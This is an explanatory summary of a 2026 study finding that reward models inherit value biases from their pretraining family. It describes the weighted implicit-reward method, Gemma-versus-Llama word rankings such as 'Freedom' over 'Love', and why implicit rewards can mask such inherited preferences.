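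In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) use the implicit reward to compare models from different families. Any two language models define an implicit reward, the one that would turn the first into the second through RLHF, even if neither was trained from the other. They computed this reward for every token shared by Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, treating each token as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

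Raw log ratios give too much weight to tokens that neither model would write. If a token's probability rises from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁹, its log ratio is 6.9, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.5 gives 1.6. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which reduces the first score to almost zero and the second to 0.48. To test this weighted score, they trained a Gemma model to favour ten words about authority, and the score recovered those words better than the alternatives did.

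In the comparison from Gemma to Llama, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Gemma and Llama models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

Explicit reward models inherit the same difference. Among ten leading reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, while Gemma-based ones ranked words about relationships higher. Christian and colleagues then trained reward models from both families on identical preference pairs. The gap narrowed early in training and then stayed stable. Mitigating it took about 100,000 pairs, and a similar gap between Qwen and the other two families remained even with that much data. The tests mostly use one-word answers, so they don't show how strongly the bias affects longer responses.

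An implicit reward can hide this kind of bias because it measures only the change from the reference model. If the reference model already favours "Love" and DPO leaves the probability of "Love" unchanged, the implicit reward for "Love" is 0, but the policy still favours it. A developer looking for inherited values therefore has to examine the policy's probabilities or compare the policy with a model from another family.
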